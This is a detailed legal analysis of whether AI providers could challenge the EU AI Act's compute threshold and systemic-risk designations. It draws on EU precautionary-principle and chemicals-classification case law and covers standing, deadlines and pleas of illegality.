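When an authority has made a complex scientific assessment, EU judges check only whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, according to paragraphs 177 to 180 of *Alpharma*. An error is manifest if it is plain enough for the court to annul the decision without substituting its own scientific judgment for the authority's. The court applies this lighter review to the authority's choice of an acceptable level of risk and, to some extent, to how it establishes complex facts.

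A company can persuade the judges that its scientific view is at least as plausible as the authority's and still lose. Pfizer was in roughly this position. SCAN's conclusion supported its case, and it argued that the studies behind the ban were not definitive. The court replied that the Council did not have to postpone its decision until further research gave a definitive answer. Given the existing research and how serious it would be to lose a last-resort antibiotic, the court found no manifest error. It also rejected Pfizer's other complaints, including its claim that the ban was disproportionate.

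A company is more likely to win if it can show that the authority used a flawed procedure to assess the risk. The court held that procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority acts on incomplete knowledge, because its measures can seriously harm a company's legal position (*Alpharma*, paragraphs 181 to 183). The authority must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially. Segnana explains that the institutions, rather than the company, must show that their scientific assessment was as thorough as possible and gave sufficient indications of a risk.

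An authority can also narrow its own discretion by publishing guidelines. Under paragraph 140 of *Alpharma*, a court will check whether a measure is consistent with guidelines the institutions have adopted for themselves. The Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle appeared too late to bind the Council in this way, but the court still treated it as a description of the law as it stood in 1998. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in 2025, before any publicly known designation, so a provider could probably hold the Commission to them.

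### Evidence that arrives later

A court judges a measure by the facts and law that were, or should have been, available to the authority when it acted (*Alpharma*, paragraph 248). If the court considered only what was available, an authority could protect a weak decision by not looking for inconvenient studies.

Some of the evidence on virginiamycin came too late to affect whether the Council's 1998 ban was lawful. In November 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2004) described its assessment of the risk that farmers' use of virginiamycin would cause Synercid-resistant infections in people. This was close to the work that SCAN had wanted to see, but whatever the FDA found could only have been a reason to change the ban.

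For the AI Act, the rule probably means that a court would judge the original choice of 10^25 by what the EU legislature knew, or should have known, in 2024. The Commission could not justify that choice with the break-ins of July 2026, nor could a provider attack it just by pointing to a small model released last month that outperforms a large one from 2024. But if the Commission designated a model now, it would have all of this evidence and would have to consider whatever was relevant to that model.

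### Alpharma and a substance the committee had not assessed

Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, another antibiotic in the Council's ban. Its complaint looks stronger than Pfizer's because SCAN had given an opinion on virginiamycin, but nobody had asked it about the risk of using bacitracin zinc as a growth promoter. A working group set up by the EU's Scientific Steering Committee was studying antibiotic resistance, but it would not report until around mid-1999, some six months after the ban.

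The court repeated that an authority may act without the competent committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraphs 209 and 213). It then accepted that the institutions had a sufficient basis in SCAN's statements about the other antibiotics and in reliable international, EU and national reports on resistance in general and the possible effects of antibiotics in feed. The court found no manifest error in the conclusion that there were serious health reasons to reserve bacitracin zinc for medical use (paragraph 313).

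An authority may sometimes act against a product that its experts have not assessed, using evidence about similar products and the general problem. This is probably the most useful part of the two judgments for anyone defending the compute threshold. How far it helps with AI depends on whether models above the threshold are similar in the relevant respects. Antibiotics at least share a biological problem, the development of resistance, which scientists had been studying since soon after the first antibiotics appeared.

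### Artegodan and the general principle

The Court of First Instance gave judgment in *Artegodan* (Case T-74/00), a case about slimming drugs, on 26 November 2002, about eleven weeks after *Pfizer*. In paragraph 184, the court described precaution as a general principle of law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks. Authorities may therefore be obliged to act, whereas in *Pfizer* the court had mainly asked whether the institutions were allowed to. The word "specific" is also consistent with the earlier rule against acting on hypothetical risks.

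*Artegodan* is a weaker example of strict review than its result suggests. The court annulled the withdrawal of the drugs mainly because the Commission had no power to order it. It added that the withdrawal would have been unlawful anyway, because there were no new scientific data on the drugs, only a change in medical opinion about how to judge such drugs. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 on the Commission's appeal, but only because the Commission lacked the power, and it did not rule on the rest of the reasoning.

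The General Court said that judges may check whether an expert opinion contains a comprehensible link between its scientific findings and its conclusions (paragraph 200). They can do this without deciding which scientists are right, and this part of the reasoning is still useful for later cases.

### Did the court mean it?

The court can be criticised for stating strict tests in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* and then applying them leniently. It insisted on independent expert advice, but excused the lack of a proper opinion on the rat study in *Pfizer* and the lack of any opinion on bacitracin zinc in *Alpharma*. It found exceptional circumstances in both cases, which it decided on the same day, and this makes the circumstances look less exceptional. Segnana himself speaks of the court's "leniency".

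He nevertheless thinks the court got it right. He argues that when scientists are unsure whether a risk is real, political bodies, not scientists, must decide whether society should accept it. Judges who reviewed the substance of that decision closely would be making it for those bodies. In his view, the formal requirements still prevent abuse, because an authority can depart from its committee only if it has other scientific material of sufficient quality.

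This is a good answer to the complaint that the Council did not follow SCAN's conclusion, but it is less convincing about the missing opinions. Ministers' democratic legitimacy does not help them judge what a study of gene transfer in rats shows, because that is a scientific question. The court could have required the Council to get a proper opinion on the study first and still left it free to ban virginiamycin.

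In both cases, the court was lenient towards institutions that could draw on published research, expert reports and at least one committee opinion on a closely related question. It did not have to decide how it would treat an authority with none of these, but such an authority would struggle to meet the tests as the court stated them.

### The tests

A court reviewing a precautionary measure would look for manifest errors, and would apply these tests:

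1. **No proof needed.** The authority may act before anyone has fully proved that the risk is real or how serious it is (*Pfizer*, paragraphs 139 to 142).
2. **No conjecture.** The authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk (paragraph 143).
3. **Adequate data at the time.** The scientific data available when the authority acts must adequately support the existence of the risk (paragraph 144). Later evidence does not count for or against the measure (*Alpharma*, paragraph 248).
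4. **A thorough and expert assessment.** The authority must first obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow, based on excellent, independent and transparent advice (*Pfizer*, paragraphs 159 and 162). It may act without its own committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (*Alpharma*, paragraphs 209 and 213).
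5. **A political choice of acceptable risk.** The authority decides how much risk society should accept, but it may not demand zero risk (*Pfizer*, paragraphs 151 and 152).
6. **Scientific reasons for departing from experts.** An authority that disregards its experts' opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific level (paragraph 199).

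## Whether the Pfizer tests apply to a classification

The *Pfizer* tests come from a case about the Council's ban on virginiamycin in animal feed. A provider can keep selling a model after it is classified as having systemic risk, so a defender of the AI Act could argue that classification is not a precautionary measure. No court has ruled on this. The argument has some force, but probably not enough to exempt the EU from showing a scientific basis.

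### Reasons to think the tests do not apply

The AI Act rests on two articles of the TFEU, and neither mentions precaution. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 concerns personal data and supports only some of the Act's law-enforcement rules, such as those on remote biometric identification. The rules on general-purpose models therefore rest on Article 114.

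The Act does not appear to name the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals. Other EU laws do, such as REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, whose first article states that the principle underpins its provisions. Recital 26 of the AI Act instead describes a "clearly defined risk-based approach" that fits the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, connects this recital with proportionality, the Treaty rule that EU action may not exceed what its objectives require. The Commission's lawyers could argue that the legislature knew how to invoke precaution and chose a different approach.

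Some of the harms are also unlike anything in the older cases. Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Scientists can test whether a resistance gene moves between bacteria in a rat, but they have no comparable way to find out how likely a chatbot is to damage an election. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, observes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms to fundamental rights, and that weighing them takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis. A court might conclude that legal tests built around toxicology do not fit such harms.

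The best argument against applying the Pfizer tests is probably that systemic-risk status bans nothing and requires the provider to assess the model's risks. If the EU had to assess those risks first, it would often need the information that the provider's assessment is meant to produce.

### Reasons to apply them anyway

The legal basis of a measure has limited bearing on whether precaution applies. The Council banned virginiamycin under agricultural legislation, but *Artegodan* described precaution as a general principle of EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union has also applied it to a measure that the European Parliament and the Council adopted under the internal-market article, now Article 114. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the maker of MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, challenged a directive that limited the amount of MMT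 in fuel and required sellers to label fuel containing metallic additives. The Court relied on the precautionary principle when it upheld the limit, and it also upheld the labelling duty.

Under Article 114(3), the Commission must also aim for a high level of protection and take account of new developments "based on scientific facts" when it proposes internal-market laws concerning health, safety, the environment or consumers. This requires less than *Pfizer*, since it does not require an expert risk assessment before every measure. But it would be odd if a law adopted under Article 114 needed no scientific support.

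The definition of systemic risk covers public health and safety, and Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons. A model that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen would threaten public health, as resistant bacteria do. A court could apply the Pfizer tests to such harms without deciding whether the tests also fit harms to democracy. The Act has only one systemic-risk status, so adequate evidence of one sufficiently serious kind of harm might be enough to support it.

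The EU might not want to argue that the precautionary principle doesn't apply to a classification. It would then have to defend the threshold under ordinary proportionality, and a provider could ask for evidence that the EU wouldn't have needed under the precautionary principle. In practice the difference may be small, because the courts give the legislature wide discretion in technical matters in both cases. A court would probably require some scientific basis under either approach, but accept less because the provider can keep its model on the market.

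Chemicals law is the closest guide here, because the EU courts have often reviewed decisions that classify a substance without banning it.

### Hazard and risk

*Pfizer* distinguished a hazard from a risk, which also depends on the probability of harm. A bottle of bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is much greater on the floor.

Under EU law, authorities classify chemicals by hazard, meaning the harm a substance can inherently cause, such as cancer. Suppliers must then label the substance accordingly. Bot (2011) explains in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Bot delivered on 24 March 2011* that a hazard label gives every user the same information, wherever and however they use the substance. (An Advocate General gives the Court of Justice non-binding advice before it rules.) The authorities can then choose protective measures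 that suit particular uses.

Bot was writing about *Nickel Institute* (Case C-14/10). In 2000 the Commission put nickel carbonate on a priority list for risk evaluation, and Denmark's environmental agency led the evaluation. The producers told the agency that no data existed on how nickel hydroxycarbonate, one of the compounds in the group, affected people. They asked to be excused from certain tests, and the agency agreed.

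The experts instead used "read-across", which means predicting the properties of an untested substance from data on similar ones. They had concluded that the nickel ion, which these compounds release, caused cancer and genetic damage. They used a compound's solubility in water to estimate how much of the ion would become available to the body. If an untested compound was about as soluble as a tested one, this could justify giving both the same classification. Denmark spent more than ten years on the nickel work and drew up proposals for over 100 compounds, according to a Danish government note on eu.dk.

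The Commission adopted the classifications in 2008 and 2009. The Nickel Institute, an industry body, challenged them in the English High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The industry argued that the Commission had inferred the compounds' properties instead of assessing them. It also pointed out that three of the four nickel carbonates never left the laboratory, so nobody would encounter them in normal use.

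Bot rejected both arguments. Scientists widely accepted read-across, and a broad range of experts had reached a consensus after considering studies of exposed workers and laboratory animals. He thought the point about laboratories rested on a confusion between hazard and risk.

The Court of Justice dismissed the whole challenge in July 2011. According to InforMEA's *Nickel Institute v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2011), the Court held that authorities can assess a substance's hazard without considering where people use it, how they come into contact with it or how much of it reaches them. It also rejected a complaint that the Commission should have waited for new studies of human health. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the Nickel Institute, notes in *ECJ rules in chemical cases* (2011) that the Court gave the Commission broad discretion because the field was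 "in essence in a state of flux", a description that fits AI at least as well as nickel.

*Nickel Institute* supports the Commission's position. A capability is much like a hazard, since a model that can plan a cyberattack can do so however many people use it. The Commission's refusal to accept safeguards as a rebuttal also resembles the Court's refusal to consider that a compound stays in the laboratory. In both systems, classification comes before risk assessment.

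However, as Ebers points out, Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk by the probability of harm as well as its severity. Systemic risk is a kind of risk under the same article. The chemicals directive, by contrast, required the Commission to classify substances by their intrinsic properties, so the Court could treat exposure as irrelevant. A provider could argue that classification under the AI Act must take account of the probability of harm, which a list of capabilities does not establish.

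The Commission could reply that Article 51 makes classification depend on capabilities or an equivalent impact and leaves the provider to disprove the risk. This reply is fairly good where the compute threshold applies, because the legislature wrote the presumption. It is weaker where the Commission designates a model, because the Commission then has to justify the classification.

### Equivalent concern

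REACH contains a list of "substances of very high concern". Suppliers must pass on information about a listed substance, and the EU may later require companies to get an authorisation to use it, but listing does not itself ban the substance. Carcinogens and several other groups can go on the list, and Article 57(f) allows other substances to be added case by case if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern". The AI Act uses similar wording when it lets the Commission designate a model with capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models.

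The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) used Article 57(f) to list HHPA and MHHPA, two industrial chemicals that can cause breathing difficulties when inhaled. Two Italian companies, Polynt and Sitre, asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the HHPA decision, but lost (*Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 2015). Counsel's *Polynt SpA and another v European Chemicals Agency* reports that the court found nothing in the wording of Article 57(f) to exclude such substances.

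The companies appealed, partly over whether ECHA had to consider workplace controls that already limited exposure. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 15 March 2017 (Case C-323/15 P), but lawyers still read the case law differently. According to *Article 57(f) REACH* by Fieldfisher, which represented the companies, the Court held that ECHA could not list a substance under this provision based on its hazards alone. ClientEarth, an environmental-law group, argues in *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU* that only a substance's capacity to cause harm matters, not the probability that it will.

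The two readings are closer than they seem because Article 57(f) contains two conditions. The first is that a substance has serious effects, which ECHA shows by examining its hazards. ClientEarth is mainly discussing this condition. The second is that those effects cause equivalent concern, and to show this ECHA may need to look further, for example at how people are exposed. ClientEarth accepts that equivalent concern is an additional condition, though it considers the burden of proving it light.

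Fieldfisher's reading is the more useful one for an AI provider. If the Commission listed a designated model's capabilities without addressing who can use them or what prevents misuse, the provider could reply that "equivalent" requires a comparison, and that a capability counts for less if hardly anyone can use it. But the companies in *Polynt* lost even though they could point to controls on exposure, so a provider should not expect too much from this argument.

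### Titanium dioxide

The titanium dioxide cases are more encouraging for a provider because the classification was annulled. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines, food and toys. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) describes the history. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed classifying the substance as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment recommended the weaker category of suspected carcinogen in 2017, and the Commission adopted this in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less.

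Manufacturers and other companies challenged the decision, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022 (Case T-279/20 and others). Chambers' *Titanium Dioxide* explains that the case centred on the "Heinrich study", which was decisive for the committee's opinion. The study exposed rats to the dust, and the committee had to work out whether so much had collected in their lungs that the results were unreliable, which required a figure for the particles' density. It used the density of single particles, but the particles tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense and take up more room in the lung. The General Court found a manifest error in the committee's assessment, and the Commission had made the same error by relying on it.

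France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* reports that they argued the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review. Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide* notes that Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice partly agreed with the criticism but dismissed the appeals (Cases C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P). Judges may not decide for themselves which density is appropriate, because this requires a scientific assessment. But they may find that the experts failed to consider all the relevant factors, as the experts had failed to do in this case.

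Bailleux, in the abstract of a case note, thinks this fine distinction reveals the Court's reluctance to review manifest errors properly. But it may suit judges in AI cases. They could decline to rule on what a benchmark score proves about a model, and still annul a designation if the Commission had ignored evidence that the test questions were in the model's training data.

The General Court's second reason for the annulment was that the law covered only substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer. According to NextInBeauty's *The Court of Justice of the EU confirms the annulment*, the General Court thought that the danger here came from specific conditions, such as particle size and overloading of the lungs. The Court of Justice did not examine this ground, so its status is uncertain. The argument probably would not help an AI provider much, since the criteria for designation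 include tools and user numbers, which are not intrinsic to a model.

The titanium dioxide cases weaken the argument that the *Pfizer* tests are irrelevant to a measure that bans nothing. The Commission had only classified titanium dioxide and required suppliers to label it, yet the courts examined the science closely enough to annul the decision. They reviewed it for manifest error and did not need to settle whether classification is a precautionary measure.

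### Does compute work like solubility?

Like read-across, the compute threshold uses a measurable quantity to infer the properties of something untested, which saves the authorities from testing every case. The nickel experts inferred what an untested compound would do from its solubility, and the legislature inferred what an unexamined model can do from its training compute.

But the nickel experts understood, at least in outline, why solubility mattered, because a compound that dissolves more readily makes more of the harmful ion available to the body. Compute measures how much calculation went into training, which a developer can use well or badly, and it has no such direct role in what the finished model does. The experts also compared each compound with others for which they had toxicological data. The AI Act names no reference model and doesn't require anyone to check that a new model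 over the threshold resembles an earlier one. Finally, the nickel data included studies of harm to workers exposed to nickel compounds. The legislature had no comparable record of harm from models over the threshold when it adopted the Act in 2024.

An inference of this kind failed in a dispute about coal-tar pitch. The Commission classified the pitch as toxic to aquatic life by adding up its toxic components as though they all dissolved in water, although the pitch barely dissolves. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015 because the Commission had not taken this low solubility into account, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, according to Lexgo's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission*. The headings of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2017) place the case under the duty to act diligently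 as well as manifest error.

A model whose developer wasted much of its compute is a bit like the pitch, because the measured quantity greatly overstates the effect. The AI Act at least lets the provider point this out in a rebuttal. If the Commission then kept the classification without addressing the evidence, the coal-tar case would be a good one to cite.

All these chemicals cases concerned measures that the Commission or ECHA adopted under existing legislation, so the courts could ask whether the authority had followed the criteria in that legislation. The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, so a challenger would have to rely on higher-ranking law, such as the Treaties or general principles like proportionality and precaution. The chemicals cases are therefore a better guide to challenges against a designation or a rejected rebuttal than to challenges against the threshold.

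REACH's tonnage rules resemble the AI Act's threshold more closely than any classification does. As Bot explains, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit a technical dossier, with test results where necessary. Above ten tonnes, Article 14 of REACH generally requires the company to assess the substance's safety and control the risks it finds. The quantity triggers these duties, without anyone first having to show that the substance is dangerous.

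If a court saw the compute threshold in this way, it would probably find that the *Pfizer* tests add little. The comparison is imperfect, because registration under REACH does not imply that a substance is dangerous, whereas the AI Act puts a model over the threshold in a category called "systemic risk" and lets the provider leave it only by disproving that risk. This is another reason to take seriously the suggestion by Hacker and his co-authors that the EU should present the threshold as a choice about who carries the duties.

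### Precaution in the academic debate

Ebers believes that the EU is right to regulate AI according to risk but that the Act often fails to do so. He criticises the Act for relying too little on empirical evidence and for not classifying case by case. He considers the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. He would correct these problems through guidelines, delegated acts and standards. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported his paper.

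The lack of case-by-case classification is a weakness of the threshold but not necessarily unlawful, since in *Alpharma* the court accepted a ban on an antibiotic that the EU's expert committee had not separately assessed. The complaint about evidence is more serious for the EU, because *Pfizer* requires adequate scientific data whether the authority regulates one product or a whole class.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, wants the EU to regulate general-purpose models but objects to the concept of systemic risk itself. He argues that the Act uses it as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models may do, and so turns this uncertainty into a legal category. The legislators added the concept late, after the release of ChatGPT. They borrowed the term from finance, where systemic risk has well-documented examples such as the mortgage crisis of 2008. Carey describes the systemic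 risks of AI models as speculative and diffuse by comparison. He also dislikes the binary classification of models and thinks the Act relies too much on companies to define the risks.

A provider might quote the word "speculative" in court, since *Pfizer* forbids measures based on a hypothetical risk. But Carey's main argument would help the EU almost as much, because the precautionary principle allows authorities to act when the science is uncertain. Ebers distinguishes risks, which have statistical probabilities, from uncertainties that nobody can quantify. The court in *Pfizer* asked whether the available data adequately supported the risk, and did not require a number. Carey relies mainly on legal theory and the sociology of risk, so the provider would need other evidence to show that the data were inadequate.

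Teichmann is more sympathetic to the Act and thinks it tries to reconcile precaution with proportionality. He sees the bans on practices such as social scoring as a "de facto" application of the precautionary principle, and the lighter rules for less dangerous systems as a reflection of proportionality. He is discussing AI systems here, not general-purpose models. If his scheme were extended to models, systemic-risk status would presumably belong with the proportionate controls, because a model with that status stays on the market.

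This would support the view that the *Pfizer* tests do not apply, but it separates precaution from proportionality more sharply than the courts do. The court in *Pfizer* also examined whether the ban was proportionate, and the Commission's Communication requires precautionary measures to be proportionate. A judge could accept Teichmann's account of the Act and still ask the EU what scientific data supported the 10^25 figure.

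## Who can sue, over which act, and by when

A provider that doubts the science behind its classification needs an act it can challenge in court. Article 263 TFEU lets the EU courts annul measures of the EU institutions that have legal effects. Applicants have two months to sue, and a company that misses the deadline loses its case regardless of its evidence. The two months run from the day the institution publishes the measure or notifies the applicant. For measures published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, they start at the end of the fourteenth day after publication. The General Court's rules of procedure add ten days, nominally to allow for distance.

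### The threshold in the Act

According to European Sources Online, the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so the period for bringing a direct action against it began at the end of 26 July. Two months and ten days later was Sunday 6 October, and the rules extend a deadline that falls on a Sunday, so the last day to sue was Monday 7 October 2024. Until then, member states could have sued without showing that the Act affected them, but none appears to have done so.

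A company can always challenge a decision addressed to it, but it can normally challenge a law only if the law is of "direct and individual concern" to it. Concern is direct if the law itself changes the company's legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever implements it. The threshold probably meets this condition, since the duties follow from it without any further decision.

Individual concern is much harder to show. The test comes from *Plaumann* (1963), where a German clementine importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the customs duty on the fruit. The Court of Justice held that a measure concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The importer lost because anyone can start importing clementines. The EU courts kept the test, and the Court of First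 Instance repeated it in almost the same words in *Monsanto Company v Commission of the European Communities* (1999).

Since 2009, the Treaty has not required individual concern for challenges to "regulatory acts" that need no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (C-583/11 P, 2013), a challenge to an EU ban on trade in seal products, the Court of Justice held that this exception does not cover legislative acts. The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act as legislation, so a company challenging it would have had to show individual concern under the *Plaumann* test.

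A rule does not individually concern the people it affects merely because they can all be identified. In *Armement coopératif artisanal vendéen (ACAV) and Others v Council* (2000), the Court of First Instance dismissed as inadmissible a challenge by French fishing businesses to an EU ban on drift-nets. In 2024 someone could probably have listed the few companies able to afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but that would not have made those companies individually concerned.

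The Court of First Instance nevertheless let Pfizer and Alpharma challenge a Council regulation that banned their antibiotics. Its reason was procedural, although Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin and, as Segnana notes, Alpharma was the only manufacturer of its own antibiotic in the European Economic Area. Each company had started a procedure to obtain a new authorisation, with procedural guarantees attached, and the ban ended or at least suspended that procedure. No AI provider had a comparable procedure under way in July 2024, because the procedure for rebuttals did not exist before the Act.

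### A status without a decision

An AI model over the compute threshold has systemic-risk status automatically, so its provider has the resulting duties without any Commission decision to annul. To sue, the provider has to find or provoke a decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also uses a threshold, 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a platform has the extra duties only after the Commission has designated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out these rules in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). The Commission designated Amazon in April 2023, which gave Amazon a decision to challenge.

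A company's safest way to get a decision it can challenge in court is to submit a rebuttal. The rebuttal has to accompany the notification, so a company that notifies without one may be giving up its easiest route to court. A letter in which the AI Office acknowledges the notification probably could not be challenged, because it has no legal effect.

The Commission might also leave the rebuttal unanswered. The provider can then use Article 265 TFEU and formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has still not taken a position after two months, the provider has another two months to bring an action for failure to act. The court could tell the Commission that it should have decided, but not which way. (The same kind of action over a failure to update the threshold would be harder to bring.)

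A provider could instead ignore the Article 55 duties, wait for a fine and contest it, or fail to notify the Commission in the hope that it designates the model. Either would produce a decision the provider could challenge, but few companies will want to risk 3% of their worldwide turnover to get into court.

### Rejected rebuttals and designations

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Commission addresses both designations and rejections of rebuttals to the provider, so the provider has standing to challenge either without passing the *Plaumann* test. It must sue in the General Court within two months and ten days of being notified. Amazon seems to have used all of this time, since the decision designating its store dates from 25 April 2023 and it sued on 5 July.

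A party that sues over either decision can also contest the threshold, even though the deadline for challenging the AI Act has long passed. Under Article 277 TFEU, the party can raise a plea of illegality, arguing that the general rule behind the decision is invalid and that the court should not apply it. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in the Amazon order that the rule must either be the legal basis of the decision or have a "direct legal connection" with it. Such a connection can exist if the rule forms part of the decision's reasoning, even if the decision does not formally cite it.

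A decision rejecting a provider's rebuttal clearly meets this condition, because the provider had to argue against the presumption in Article 51(2). So does a decision designating a model because it crossed the threshold and its provider did not notify the Commission.

The link is less certain if the Commission designates a model below 10^25 on the Annex XIII criteria, because the Commission could say that it did not use the presumption. The provider's best answer would be that "equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b) calls for a comparison, and that the Commission compared the model with models over the threshold. If the decision does make that comparison, a court would probably admit the plea. But the provider might win on the threshold and still lose the case, because a designation that rests on good evidence about the model doesn't need the presumption.

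A provider might also want to challenge the Article 55 duties in the same action. Amazon similarly argued, in challenging its designation under the DSA, that the duty to publish a searchable archive of its advertising was unlawful. The Commission replied that the duty was not a reason for the designation, so the designation would stand even if the plea succeeded. In March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, who decides urgent applications, thought the link between the duty and the designation might be too indirect. He also noted that the Court had not yet settled the question and that, under earlier judgments, parts of a single legal regime should not be artificially separated. An AI provider would be wise to challenge Article 51(2) as well.

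If the plea succeeds, the court sets Article 51(2) aside in that case only. The provision would remain in the Act, although the Commission would struggle to keep applying it to other providers.

A plea of illegality works only against general rules, so a provider that misses the deadline for contesting a designation cannot argue, once fined, that the designation was wrong. In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company that could undoubtedly have challenged a decision directly, but did not, may not dispute its validity later before a national court. The EU courts apply the same principle to pleas of illegality.

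Outsiders are much less likely to be allowed to sue. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, a civil-society group that believes the model is dangerous would have to show direct and individual concern, because the decision isn't addressed to it. A worry it shares with the rest of the public would not be enough. A competitor that is subject to the duties itself might have a slightly better chance, but it would still have to explain what distinguishes it from other competitors. In practice, most challenges will come from companies that want less regulation.

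### The deadlines in one example

Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 December 2026 and notifies the provider the same day. The dates would be as follows:

- 12 July 2024: the AI Act appears in the Official Journal.
- 7 October 2024: the period for a direct action against the Act ends.
- 1 December 2026: the Commission notifies the designation, and the Article 55 duties begin.
- 11 February 2027: the provider's last day to sue. Its application should already contain the plea of illegality against Article 51(2), because the General Court does not normally accept new arguments later.
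- 1 June 2027: the provider may ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

The provider is likely to wait years for a judgment. The General Court dismissed Amazon's main action in November 2025, more than 28 months after Amazon brought it. At that pace, the judgment in this example would come in mid-2029, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

### The published list and a refusal to reassess

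A provider probably cannot separately challenge its model's entry on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. A measure is open to challenge only if it changes the applicant's legal position, and an entry records a status that the model already has. REACH's list of substances of very high concern is different, because suppliers' duties depend on the listing. A challenge might be possible if the Commission listed a model that was neither over the threshold nor designated. The entry would then be the Commission's first statement that the model had the status, and the provider could argue that it amounted to a designation without the proper procedure.

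A provider may care more about the information published in an entry than about the model's systemic-risk status. For example, if the Commission decided to publish a compute estimate that the provider considered a trade secret, the provider could challenge that decision without disputing the status.

If a provider asks the Commission to reassess its model's designation and the Commission refuses, the refusal is a decision addressed to the provider. However, the EU courts do not hear challenges to decisions that merely confirm an earlier one that has become final, since companies could otherwise get around an expired deadline by sending a new request. The provider's ability to sue therefore depends on whether its request contained substantial new facts. If newer models had far surpassed the designated one and the Commission refused to examine the evidence, the provider could probably sue over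 the refusal, but it could not use that case to argue that the designation had been wrong from the start.

If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, it has taken a new decision on the merits, and a new two-month period to sue begins.

### A delegated act that changes the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is not legislation, so under *Inuit Tapiriit* it counts as a regulatory act. To challenge it, a company needs to show only that the act concerns it directly and does not need implementing measures. A company can therefore challenge a threshold amended by the Commission more easily than one set by the legislature.

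If the Commission lowered the threshold, a provider whose model then exceeded it would have a good case for standing, because the model would gain systemic-risk status automatically. The Commission might reply that rejecting a provider's rebuttal would be an implementing measure, and that the provider should wait for a rejection before suing. This seems wrong for a provider that doesn't dispute its model's capabilities, since the duties would bind it without any rejection.

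The Commission is more likely to raise the threshold. A provider still above the new threshold could hardly seek annulment of the change, because that would only restore the old threshold of 10^25. A member state that thought the change released too many models could sue, as could the Parliament or the Council. They would have two months, ten days and the extra fourteen days from publication in the Official Journal.

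A provider with clear standing to challenge a delegated act should do so straight away. If it waited until the Commission rejected its rebuttal, the Commission would probably invoke *TWD* against it.

The Digital Omnibus does not set a new deadline for challenging the AI Act. Amending a provision can create a new right to challenge it, along with any unamended provisions that form a whole with it, but the Omnibus did not amend Articles 51, 52 or 55. The time limit for challenging the Omnibus directly ended on 19 October 2026.

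### Fines

A fine is a decision addressed to the provider, and the usual deadline for challenging it applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

A provider that never submitted a rebuttal may get its first chance to challenge the threshold in Article 51(2) when the Commission fines it. If the fine is for failing to evaluate a model as Article 55 requires, the Commission has to explain in its decision why Article 55 applies, and that explanation will include Article 51(2). But if the fine is for a misleading answer to an information request, the challenge will probably fail, because the duty to answer does not depend on the threshold.

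### National courts

Many challenges to EU rules start in a national court. Afton and the Nickel Institute reached the Court of Justice this way, without having to show individual concern. A national court may find an EU rule valid, but in *Foto-Frost* (1987) the Court of Justice held that it alone may declare EU acts invalid, because otherwise the same rule could be valid in one member state and invalid in another. A national court with serious doubts about a rule's validity must therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice, and the two-month limit does not apply to the party who raises it.

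This route should work well for most of the AI Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which member states and the Commission share enforcement. A company could contest a national authority's decision about its AI system and ask the court to refer a question about the rule behind that decision.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88* page shows that the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which contains the rules on general-purpose models. So no French or Irish regulator will issue an order under Article 55 that a provider could challenge in a French or Irish court. If the provider sued a national authority anyway, the authority could reply that it had no power over the matter.

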